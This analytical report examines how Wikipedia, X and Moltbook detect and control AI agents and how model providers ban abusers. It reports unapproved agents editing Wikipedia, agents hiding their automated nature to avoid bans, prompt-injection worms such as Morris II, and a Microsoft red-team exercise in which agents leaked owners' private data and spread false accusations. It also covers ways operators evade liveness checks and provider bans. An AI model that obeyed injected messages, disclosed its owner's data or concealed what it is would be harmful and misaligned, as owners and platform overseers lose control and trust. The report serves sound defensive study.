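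Jacobs has a point about the attempts to identify him. The bot policy requires an operator to name a Wikipedia account, which can be a pseudonym. According to the agent, one editor asked for Jacobs' GitHub and LinkedIn profiles, which goes well beyond that requirement. Wikipedia also has strict rules against revealing users' identities, and the agent may have broken them by giving a name. But Jacobs could have avoided most of this by applying for approval under an account name and answering questions himself.

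His defence of the articles is weaker. According to IBTimes UK, the agent said it verified every citation using online catalogues of academic papers. A catalogue can confirm that a paper exists and has the right title and authors, but someone has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Jacobs told reporters that he had stopped monitoring the agent in detail after the first few articles, and that some of its work was "quite strange". So Wikipedia's volunteers were the first people to check much of what it published.

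The editors' main concern was volume. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair. If an agent wrote an article every ten minutes and a volunteer took 20 minutes to check the sources in each, one day's output of 144 articles would take 48 hours to check. Even if 95% of the articles were sound, volunteers would still have to read them all to find the other seven or so.

New human editors also make work for others, but some of them learn the rules and go on to check articles themselves.

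TomWikiAssist wrote far fewer than 144 articles a day, and The Wikipedian judged that it had caused more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. The editors were reacting to a broader problem that was already exhausting them. 404 Media quotes a complaint that administrators were getting more and more reports about language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". After a day of talking to Wikipedians in April, Villa (2026), a former Wikimedia lawyer, wrote that they were experiencing AI as an "outright high-volume assault". On that evidence, refusing unsupervised article writing was reasonable, even if some of this agent's articles would have been worth keeping.

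### Agents that do not declare themselves

Prior approval relies on operators to come forward. TomWikiAssist's operator did not, but the agent answered truthfully when an editor asked. Volunteers were already suspicious of its writing, so its honesty was only part of the reason it was caught. Still, its answer simplified the case by establishing that the account was automated and unapproved. ForkLog reports that Lebleu called this fortunate, since other agents have an incentive to hide what they are to avoid a ban.

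On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making machine-written changes to various articles. According to The Wikipedian, it ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses, so blocking cloud companies' addresses would not have kept it out, though it would have protected DseWiki. HermeneuticMind stopped editing and an administrator blocked it. The bot policy gave editors grounds to act, but they had to find the account by reading its edits, and nobody knows how many similar accounts they have missed.

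Editing speed is becoming less useful for detecting bots. Older bots often edited faster than a person could, but an agent can be set to make only a few changes an hour. It may also attract less attention if it alters existing articles, since volunteers routinely review every new one. One editor argued in the February discussion that it makes no practical difference whether an account is an agent or a person pretending to be one. That is true when editors are deciding whether to keep an edit, but the difference matters more when they decide what to do about the account, because blocking one agent does not stop its operator from starting another.

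The policy gives operators with a narrow, useful task a good reason to apply, because approval brings higher technical limits and avoids a sudden block. An operator whose agent writes articles can expect only a refusal, so the rule encourages that operator to stay quiet. In early March, Jacobs had a legitimate alternative. The policy lets a bot work on its operator's own user pages without approval if it isn't disruptive, so he could have kept the agent's drafts there and checked them himself. From 20 March, he could no longer move the generated text into an article, even after checking it.

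Large companies' agents can bypass the process too. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the edits the Wikimedia Foundation attributed to OpenAI in October had no approval, though they were on pages that general readers do not see. The foundation also said that heavy traffic from the agents "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Bot approval would not have prevented that, because the policy requires permission only for recorded actions such as editing a page or uploading a file. The policy also forbids bots to download large parts of the encyclopedia page by page, but since agents that only read do not need approval, the foundation has to limit such traffic on its own servers.

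## X: removing chatbot accounts and testing for a live person

X, formerly Twitter, makes most decisions about blocking accounts privately, using data that only the company can see, whereas anyone can read a Wikipedia account's edits and dispute a block. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. In October, it began asking suspicious accounts for proof that a living person was using them.

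### The July removals

Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the removals and then posted updates for about a day. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reproduces many of them. He described the violation as "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop". This description covers automation rather than AI-written text, so it does not apply to a person who asks a chatbot for a reply and posts it by hand, although Wikipedia's guideline would forbid the equivalent in an article.

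According to Bier, the operators of most of the accounts posted "thought-leadership slop" about AI to gain followers, hoping AI companies would then pay them for promotion. Losing an account with followers hurts its operator more than losing a new one, because the replacement starts with none. The accounts may not have been autonomous agents, because a short script that sends each new post to a model and publishes the answer would also match what Bier described.

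His posts did not name the signals X used to find the accounts. Secrecy can keep a filter working for longer, as Mastodon's administrators hoped during the "Boom Protocol" registrations, but people who are wrongly accused then have to guess why they were flagged. One user, whom X reinstated about 12 hours after he asked for a review, wondered whether it was because he had called an app a scam.

The updates also contain little about how spammers adapted that day. When a user mentioned that some spammers were writing replies with Grok, X's own chatbot, Bier answered that X had blocked that method the day before. He also said that one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, an average of once every four or five days, each time after X blocked the previous method.

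Bier said X takes 12 to 18 hours to respond. If X had always been that fast, the spammer would have had a working method for only 20 to 30 days of the six months. But Bier presented this speed as an improvement, so the earlier methods may have lasted longer.

### A small part of X's bot problem

X has about 300 million monthly users, according to the security company Bitdefender, so the 42,000 accounts removed in July were about one for every 7,100 users. There is no reliable current estimate of how many accounts are bots. Before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, Twitter estimated that less than 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to were false or spam accounts, and Musk argued that the true share was much higher. If 5% of the 300 million were bots, there would be 15 million, and the July sweep would have removed 0.28% of them. If 1% were bots, it would have removed 1.4%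 of them.

The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes one user who welcomed the news but felt that "there are millions more left".

The sweep was also small by X's standards. X suspended about 800 million accounts in 2024, or more than 1,500 a minute. In October 2025 it removed 1.7 million bots to reduce spam replies, according to Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*. *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) reports that Bier gave a rate of 208 a minute in April. At that rate, the sweep's 42,000 accounts would take less than three and a half hours. In August, X reported a single Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, only 200 of them had spread the posts against AI data centres that X highlighted, and X did not say what the others were posting.

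These totals probably count different things. The 2024 figure may include many accounts that X closed before they posted anything, while the July accounts were already talking to people. None of the totals measures how many bots X missed or how quickly the operators returned.

Outsiders can measure some of this by buying fake engagement and watching how a platform responds. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), from the NATO StratCom COE research centre in Riga, assesses whether platforms block the creation of fake accounts, remove existing ones and respond to reports. It also considers the price of fake engagement, which should rise if a platform's controls work.

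### Text, timing and connections

X does not publish its detection methods, but researchers have tested the main kinds of evidence on public data. Text is the least dependable of these. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, 2023) examined 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to write their posts with ChatGPT. The researchers found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted messages in which the model identified itself. Leading detectors of AI-written text could not reliably distinguish these accounts from human ones. The connections between the accounts were better evidence, because they replied to and reposted one another in a dense cluster.

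That sample came from a careless operator. A more careful one would have filtered out the messages that gave the accounts away, and a person running a single agent would not create a cluster of accounts to detect.

Reply timing can expose the crudest accounts. Cubbins (2026), in *X API blocks automated spam replies*, describes bots whose replies appeared seconds after a popular post. An operator can add a delay, but fewer people will probably see a reply that arrives 20 minutes late. A timing rule can therefore reduce the reach of spam even when spammers know about it.

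Good results on older bots are a poor guide to newer ones. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (Chris Hays, Zachary Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) found that very simple rules did almost as well as the best detectors on most public datasets. Detectors trained on some datasets did badly on others. Much of the detectors' apparent accuracy came from quirks in how researchers had gathered and labelled the accounts.

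Language models can also make bot accounts harder to detect. An older bot might repeat one advertisement all day, but a language model can write a different reply to every post and answer questions about it. In *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024), Shangbin Feng, Herun Wan and colleagues trained language models to detect bots using 1,000 labelled examples, and beat earlier detectors by up to 9.1%. But when they used language models to disguise bots, the performance of existing detectors fell by up to 29.6%.

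Behaviour seems to be a more reliable sign of a bot than text is. The 2026 study of account histories also found this, though its test accounts probably included a much larger share of bots than a real platform does.

### What the liveness check asks for

When X is unsure about a flagged account, it asks for more evidence. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes the company as saying it may check accounts with "unusual or automated-looking activity". According to Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026), the user can submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera.

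*Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) notes that liveness tests can examine a finger or voice as well as a face. A test can wrongly accept a fake or reject a real person. Making it stricter usually means that it accepts fewer fakes but rejects more real people.

The choice of method affects the user's privacy. With Face ID and Touch ID, the phone makes the comparison and gives the app only the result, whereas a selfie video shows the user's face to whoever analyses it. X's *ID Verification Policy & Privacy* named Au10tix as the processor for an older identity check. Au10tix deleted selfies as soon as it had a result and images of identity documents within 72 hours, but kept the data it had extracted from them for 30 days to allow for appeals. Those terms may not apply to the new videos, and it is harder to establish who processes these, how long anyone keeps them and what happens to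 an account that fails.

The press had reported no pass rates for the check by early December 2026, so any estimate of its effect has to be based on assumed rates.

### Why a second test helps

In the earlier invented example, a detector flagged 950,000 agents and 990,000 humans. If the platform removed them all, only 49% of the removed accounts would be agents.

Suppose it sends them all a liveness check instead, which 98% of the humans and 10% of the agents pass. It then removes 855,000 agents and locks out 19,800 humans, one-fiftieth as many as without the check. About 98% of the accounts it removes belong to agents.

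The first test is still necessary. If the platform sent the check to all 100 million accounts, the same 2% failure rate would lock out 1.98 million people. The platform would remove 900,000 of its 1 million agents, but only 31% of the accounts it removed would be agents. It would also ask 99 million people for proof, a hundred times as many as before.

Combining two tests helps most when their errors are unrelated. A liveness check works well alongside a bot detector because it measures something other than account behaviour. A detector may flag a person who posts at odd hours as a bot, but that person can use a fingerprint reader as easily as anyone else.

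The weakest assumption is that only 10% of flagged agents pass the check, because tools that generate faces are improving and operators can pay people to take it. The table changes only this percentage, so the number of people locked out stays at 19,800. The third column includes the 50,000 agents that the detector never flagged.

| Flagged agents that pass | Agents removed | Agents still on the platform | Removals that are right |
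|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 855,000 | 145,000 | 98% |
| 30% | 665,000 | 335,000 | 97% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 525,000 | 96% |
| 90% | 95,000 | 905,000 | 83% |
| 98% | 19,000 | 981,000 | 49% |

As more agents pass the check, the share of correct removals hardly falls at first. It is still 96% when half of the flagged agents pass, although more than half of all agents then stay on the platform. A platform that published only this share could report excellent results while its check was failing. Once agents pass as often as humans, the check no longer helps distinguish them, and the share returns to its initial 49%.

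Paying people to pass live-person checks need not be expensive. If each check took half a minute, 42,000 accounts would require 350 hours of work. At $5 an hour, that comes to $1,750, or about four cents an account. Repeating the check would raise the cost but also interrupt real users more often.

Even with better cameras, the check shows only that someone was present at that moment, not that this person writes the posts or has only one account. The operator of a single agent can pass with his own face and then let the agent run the account. Personhood credentials, digital proofs that the holder is a real and distinct person, are meant to stop one person from vouching for many accounts.

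### People who fail or refuse

A 98% pass rate for humans may also be too high, because people can fail by declining to take part. Developments Today, drawing on reporting by WIRED, describes people who rarely or never posted and were suspended in X's bot removals. Some used their accounts to collect adult material, separate from their main social identities. These users have a particular reason not to send X a video of their face, and the habits that make them value privacy may have made them look like bots.

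If a quarter of the flagged humans failed or refused the test, the platform would lock out 247,500 people, more than 12 times as many as in the original example. With 10% of agents passing, about 78% of the accounts it removed would belong to agents. Fingerprint and hand-wave checks should keep some of these people on the platform if their devices support such checks.

X's earlier mistakes show why appeals also matter. In March 2026, a fault in a new spam filter wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that users complained of vague notices, instant rejections of their appeals and emails announcing restorations that had not happened. Bier later said that X had reinstated 99% of the affected accounts. A liveness check would have given those users a way to show they were human instead of just waiting, although a faulty filter could still have made many of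 them take it.

### Which agents X allows

X does not ban all automated accounts. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, let a program publish original posts for information or entertainment. They forbid automated likes and unsolicited mass replies, and an AI bot that writes replies needs X's written approval first. X's *Developer Guidelines* add that an automated account must:

- carry an "Automated" label on its profile
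- name its operator in its biography
- be linked to an account that a person manages
- act only through the official API, the interface X provides for other companies' software.

An agent that operates the website through a browser, as a person would, risks permanent suspension even if its posts are harmless.

X's *About automated account labels* explains that the person who manages a bot turns on its label, which also shows readers whose bot it is. Because the label depends on the operator's cooperation, it helps people deal with honest operators but does little about dishonest ones, as with Wikipedia's bot approvals.

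Bier has described a much stricter policy. Social Media Today quotes his warning that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X will probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner is only experimenting. Taken literally, that would cover the bots that X's written rules allow. It would also make declaring a bot risky, since linking it to a personal account shows X which other account to suspend. Bier may have had only undeclared bots in mind, but an operator deciding whether to declare an agent would want X to confirm that in writing.

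Cubbins reports that since 23 February 2026, X has also let software using the API on an ordinary plan reply only if the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted its account. Customers on the Enterprise plan, which is meant for large businesses, are exempt. X can enforce this limit without detecting bots, and it does not affect people who type their own replies. However, X found the 42,000 accounts five months after the limit took effect. Many of them had probably been posting by some other route, where X still has to rely on detection.

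X also offers a more controlled kind of account. X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API* describes bots that have no password and carry the label "Automated by", followed by the owner's name. They can read posts and exchange direct messages but cannot publish posts. A developer's project gets one bot by default, and the owner can cut off its access with a single command. This design suits a customer service bot but is of little use to an agent seeking a public following.

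### iLands agents on X

By 23 October 2026, iLands had counted 5,210 agents that had published something, interacted with someone or updated their profile on X at least once. This total is cumulative and does not show how many were still active.

X's rules could permit or forbid these accounts, depending on what each one does. A labelled agent that posts its own stories through the API and names the person behind it seems to comply. To answer strangers, it needs X's approval, and even then it may not approach them uninvited. The iLands count combines posts, interactions and profile changes, so readers cannot tell from it how many agents followed the rules.

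X lets one developer automate several accounts if they serve different purposes, such as weather reports for different cities, so the number of accounts is not itself a violation. An agent that sings and another that researches history would probably qualify. A thousand agents offering the same $20 research report would look much more like the duplication that X prohibits.

Charging for access might restrain the agents more than the labels do. Czuryszkiewicz (2026), writing for a company that sells social media software, gives X's prices as $0.005 to read a post, $0.015 to publish one and $0.20 to publish one with a link. One post a day without a link would add about 7% to the average iLands agent's daily computing cost of $0.23, but a post linking to the agent's shop would nearly double it. Reading 50 posts a day in search of customers would cost $0.25, more than the agent's daily computing.

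If all 5,210 agents published one post with a link every day, X would charge their operators $1,042 a day. Sending the same link by email costs almost nothing, so agents with something to sell have a reason to keep using email. The fees also apply only to operators who follow the rules and use the official API. An operator who scripts the website instead avoids them until X catches the account.

PawLogic, the company behind iLands, might not be eligible for those prices. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, notes that X intends them for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users, and still requires the Enterprise plan for commercial uses. If PawLogic connects its agents to X as a commercial service, it would probably need the Enterprise plan, which would exempt the agents from the technical limit on replies. X would then have to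 enforce its ban on unsolicited replies through its contract with PawLogic, and could cut off all the agents by ending the company's access.

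## Moltbook: a social network for agents, and the model providers behind it

Moltbook is a discussion forum that opened on 28 January 2026. Its rules allow only AI agents to post, comment and vote, while people may only read, so it has to detect human participants, whereas X tries to detect agents. Within days, Moltbook's agents had founded a joke religion and published manifestos against humanity, which many observers took as a sign that the agents were acting on their own. Researchers then tried to establish how much of this came from the agents and how much from the people operating them.

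### An assistant with its owner's passwords

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that works in the background on a user's computer or a rented server and can use any language model. Axios reports that OpenClaw can read and write the user's files, use the browser and email inbox, and store login details. An assistant needs that access to answer email or book a trip, but anyone who steers the agent gains the same access. Token Security estimated in early February that 22% of its customers had employees using OpenClaw.

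According to *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a few editable text files define each agent. One holds its personality, another its memory, and a third a timer that wakes it on a schedule. The program reloads these files each time the agent wakes. The agent can therefore act while its owner is asleep, but it still works from instructions that its owner wrote or allowed it to revise.

To join Moltbook, an owner installs a set of instructions from the site, then confirms the agent by email and with a post on X. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), the agent's instructions are to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and work through it, reading the latest posts and perhaps commenting or writing a new one.

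### Seventeen thousand owners

At the end of January, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database showed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how many agents a person could register, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. An outsider could also have posted as any agent or rewritten any post until Moltbook fixed the flaw, a few hours after Wiz reported it.

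The average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show how many a typical owner had. If 16,000 of the 17,000 owners had one agent each, the other 1,000 would have had an average of 1,484 each. However the agents were distributed, the number of accounts expressing a view was a poor guide to how many people or independent programs held it. An owner with 88 agents could give a post 88 upvotes, or have 88 accounts agree with one another in the comments. If each account were limited to 100 comments a day, that owner could still post 8,800 a day.

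Zerhoudi and colleagues inferred that Moltbook had no bot farms, because only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to its agents were linked to more than one. Their conclusion differs from Wiz's partly because Wiz counted every registration, while they collected only about 108,000 profiles. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) likewise found only about 185,000 active agents, so most of the 1.5 million registered agents probably never did anything.

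But a person can open several X accounts, so the requirement makes each extra agent more work to register without showing that it has a different owner. About 71% of the linked X accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers. Some of these surely belonged to people who had opened an account just to register an agent.

### A puzzle that people can pass

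Even when one owner runs only one agent, it is unclear who writes the agent's posts. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

Moltbook responded in February with a reversed CAPTCHA. An ordinary CAPTCHA is a task that should be easy for people and hard for programs, although Lewis notes that agents have beaten every variety in recent evaluations. Moltbook's version is a maths puzzle that should be easy for a language model, and the post stays hidden until Moltbook receives the correct answer.

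The puzzle cannot exclude people, because it tests only whether someone can supply the answer. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that a person can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model, and then publish through an agent's account. A harder puzzle would not help much, because an owner can tell a genuine agent exactly what to write and the agent will solve the puzzle itself. X's liveness check also does not show who writes the posts.

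The puzzle did hold back a lot of posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after 25 February, when Moltbook wrote the puzzle into its instructions for agents:

| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts a day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| Share that passed the puzzle | 60.3% | 27.6% |
| Share still waiting | 28.7% | 66.8% |
| Share flagged as spam | 8.3% | 15.6% |

The share of posts that passed the puzzle fell by more than half, but the number that passed rose from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day because agents were posting much more. Moltbook had relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may have had nothing to do with the surge. The puzzle didn't prevent the increase in spam. The posts still waiting could include many from honest agents whose owners had not updated their instructions, but nobody has counted them.

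Admitting only real agents would not have made the site safe, because an agent that follows a malicious post can do the same damage whether a person or a program wrote it. 10a Labs classified 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and judged 18.28% toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were in the "manipulative" class, which 10a Labs warns may be too broad. A specialist checked the 1.48% that the classifier had marked as malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords.

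### Telling people from timers

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish posts prompted by humans from automatic ones using only the times at which each account posted. OpenClaw's timer woke Moltbook agents at intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. If an owner tells the agent to post something right away, the intervals become less even. Li excluded comments because an agent can reply to a mention as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the timer.

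The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose one agent posts six times, with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. The average gap is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours, and the CV is 0.16. Another agent's owner prompts it in bursts, leaving gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 9 hours, 30 minutes and 10 hours. The average is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 4.5 hours and the CV is 1.13. Because the CV divides the standard deviation by the average, it can be compared fairly between agents that post often and those that post rarely.

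Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days, ending on 10 February. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for classification. Li treated a CV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

| CV | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous, very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
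| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous, regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced, irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced, very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

On this reading, 15.3% of the classified accounts were autonomous and 54.8% were under human influence. However, 82% of the agents in the data posted too rarely to classify, so the 5,387 accounts classified as human-influenced were less than a tenth of the total.

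### How well the timing method holds up

Li had no list of accounts known to be automatic or human-driven, and so could not calculate an error rate. Li instead checked whether other evidence supported the classification, and it did not. Promotional language and other suspicious content were not significantly more common among irregular accounts than among regular ones, and the kinds of X account that owned the two groups did not differ significantly either.

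A version Li released five days earlier did find such links. For example, the share of agents whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% among the most regular accounts to 28.5% among the least regular. That version classified accounts with as few as three posts over a shorter period, and put 26.5% of them in the autonomous classes and 36.8% in the human-influenced ones. The large change between versions shows that the result depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the analysis.

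Li therefore relies mainly on an unplanned outage. The security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when the site returned on 3 February, every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after its return, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under close human control came back first.

This check is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% figure seems to come from the earlier analysis, since the later one puts 54.8% of accounts in the irregular classes. Using the later figure makes the gap much smaller. Elsewhere in the paper, Li says the timer-driven agents resumed before the human operators did, which contradicts the main claim. Every agent also needed its owner to reconnect it, so a quick return shows that the owner was attentive, but the owner might still have left the agent to write its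 own posts.

The larger difficulty is that an agent can post irregularly without human help. Li assumes a steady timer, based on the instructions, but an agent decides each time it wakes whether to post. If it posts at random on a fraction p of its wakings, its CV is √(1 − p). It would have to post on three out of four wakings to reach 0.5 and count as autonomous. An agent that posted on one in four would have a CV of 0.87 and count as mixed.

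Skipped wakings alone can't push the CV above 1, but a change to the timer can. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook shortened the timer from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li's data covers. An agent that posted at every waking, with ten gaps of four hours followed by 80 gaps of half an hour, would have a CV of 1.24. Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even though no human had intervened.

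The outage could have had an even stronger effect. Li describes it as lasting 44 hours, but the stated times are about 68 hours apart. An agent with 30 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours has a CV of 1.86. Unless Li removed that gap from the calculation, the method would have misclassified many of the steadiest agents. The autonomous share was indeed far higher over shorter periods after the restart, at 47.9% for 3 to 6 February and 39.3% for 7 to 10 February.

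An automated account can have irregular timing, because programs often work in bursts and then stop. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the gaps between all actions, including comments, for the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study. They classed 99 as irregular, yet most of these worked faster than any person could. One had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

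A low CV is therefore fairly good evidence that a timer triggered an agent's posts, but a high CV doesn't reliably show that a person did. The method also measures only who or what started a post. If an owner wrote "promote my cryptocurrency" into the personality file and never touched the agent again, it would post at regular intervals while still following the owner's instruction. Li acknowledges that someone who wanted to look autonomous could schedule prompts at even intervals.

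The same caution applies to Li's most widely noticed finding. None of six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous account, but Li could classify the first poster for only four of them. If 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Other evidence does suggest that people were behind some of the behavior on Moltbook. In *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, published by the Norwegian research institute Simula, Michael Riegler, who studied Moltbook there, says people had instructed some of the worst-behaved agents, including one called "AdolfHitler", to act that way.

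Timing worked better for linking accounts. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of the total in Li's first ten days of data. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four, though their comments were more varied than usual, which could mean several operators. Either way, independent agents are very unlikely to have commented at nearly the same time on 877 posts. A platform for people could also compare the timing of comments to find accounts that are run together, without having to decide whether any one of them is an agent.

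### Rules that agents read and rules that servers enforce

Unlike X, Moltbook can change what thousands of agents do by editing a file, because its agents regularly fetch instructions from its server and follow them. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of these instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes.

The clearest effect followed a new version in early March, which told agents not to post just because some time had passed. Posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, although the data cover only the first four days. General advice had done much less. The files had long recommended upvoting good posts, but 97.3% of comments never received an upvote. After the checklist itself told agents to upvote, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

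An instruction restrains only programs that read and follow it. On 31 January, the files introduced a limit of 100 comments a day. Five days later, the four accounts that Li identified posted 118,199 comments in one day, nearly 30,000 each, which shows that Moltbook's server was not enforcing the limit on them. Their share of comments then fell to 0.5%, which Li attributes to action by the platform.

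The effect of limits for newcomers is harder to judge. From 8 February, an agent could make only three posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the limits. But posts hardly changed, averaging 3.6, which is above the supposed maximum. Comments and other actions fell from about 29 to fewer than one, which a ceiling of 20 comments can't explain. Many of the new agents seem to have joined only to post in bulk, and the site's total number of comments collapsed in the same week.

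The arrangement also puts owners at risk. If an agent follows instructions in a file on someone else's server, whoever controls that server can direct the agent, which may have access to its owner's inbox through OpenClaw.

### Messages that pass from one assistant to the next

Posts can also steer the agents that read them. Simula's researchers found that more than 2% of the content they examined was meant to manipulate agents through hidden instructions. Such a message may also cause an agent to pass it on to other people's assistants.

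Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with email in their 2024 paper *Here Comes the AI Worm*. They called their test message Morris II, after the worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. In a closed system of AI email assistants, a single message made an assistant disclose personal data and copy the message into its outgoing mail. The copy then affected the next assistant without any user having to click on anything.

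They also proposed a filter that detects when an assistant repeats what it has just received. In their tests it caught every copy of the message and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. At those rates, if one email in 1,000 carried such a message, the filter would flag 100 real cases in every 100,000 emails, along with about 1,500 harmless ones. Only 6% of its warnings would be right. That would be a nuisance in a real mailbox, but the filter could still be useful if it only held the assistant's reply until the user approved it.

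Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on a larger system two years later. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had spent weeks on an internal platform with a public forum and private messages. The researchers messaged one agent, asking it to share its owner's private wallet data and forward the request. The request reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed its owner's data and chose the next recipient itself.

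The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It used over 100 calls to AI models, which the agents' owners paid for, and stopped only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. The platform's 30-minute wait between posts didn't slow the message because it travelled privately.

Each agent passed the message to one other, so the message's reproduction number was 1 and its spread neither grew nor died out. If every agent had forwarded it to two new agents, the sixth round alone would have reached 64 agents. Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many times a message can be passed on, which would end the chain whatever the individual agents decided. It also recommends isolating agents when a message seems to be spreading and recording which agent sent what to whom.

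Some agents on the platform became harder to fool. After the researchers' attacks set off a discussion, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused requests that had worked before. Only a few agents started the change. Microsoft Research calls these early signs and gives no figures for how much resistance improved.

The same openness to other agents' opinions could also do harm. In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation, and 42 agents added 299 comments, some with invented evidence. In a third test, they used three fake accounts that vouched for one another, and many agents handed over private information. One agent refused, writing that "a chorus is not a credential". That caution is sensible on any site where one person may own 88 accounts, because accounts that vouch for one another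 may have the same owner.

In both laboratory experiments, the researchers started each message themselves on systems they controlled, and neither experiment shows that such a message has spread among the public's assistants. Simula's 2% figure counts attempts on a public site but doesn't measure how many agents complied. The experiments do show that testing agents one at a time can miss a weakness that appears only when they exchange messages.

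### What a model provider can see and stop

A model provider can see much more of an agent's activity than the posts visible to Moltbook. Each time an OpenClaw agent runs, it sends the provider a request that includes its personality, its instructions and whatever it has just read. Eighty-eight accounts that look unrelated on Moltbook may all use the same key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer. The provider can use that key to link them without studying their posting times, and can also see what they do on other sites.

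Providers automatically check these records for signs of fraud, hacking or bulk spam, and investigators can then examine the suspicious accounts. A provider can revoke one key, which stops every program that uses it, or ban the customer. Revoking the key is better when it may have been stolen. Wiz found OpenAI keys in private messages between Moltbook agents, which anyone who opened the database could read. If a spammer had used one of those keys, the provider's records would have linked the spam to the key's owner.

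It is harder to say which providers have the most influence over Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profiles, and 89% of those named Anthropic's Claude. Owners who advertise their model may not be typical.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of bans, though none of the following cases concerned Moltbook:

| Reported | Provider | What the provider found and did |
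|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Banned the accounts of a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since February 2024 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Banned accounts behind a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group |
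| February 2026 | Anthropic | Found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese AI companies had allegedly used to copy Claude's abilities |

The spying campaign came the closest of these to an autonomous agent, since Claude carried out most of the steps with only occasional human decisions. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them. By then a small number of the break-ins had succeeded. OpenAI's 40 networks average about two a month, and many were people using a chatbot to write propaganda or scams.

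These reports show that providers can find organised abuse and cut it off, but not what share of it they find, because only the providers see the records and they report the cases they have caught.

### Where a ban stops working

An operator banned by a model provider still has the agent's files. Because OpenClaw works with any model, the operator can leave those files unchanged and switch to another provider or, with a suitable computer, to an open-weight model. With an open-weight model, web hosts and the platforms the agent visits would have to stop it. They would also have to stop an agent that copies itself to other machines.

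Resellers also weaken bans, because they buy access from a provider and sell it on, so the provider sees the reseller's accounts and not the people using them. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. That is fewer than 700 per account on average, which may not look unusual for a single customer. Anthropic said that one reselling network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any it lost. Closing such accounts one by one raises the reseller's costs, but an operator using them may notice at most a short interruption.

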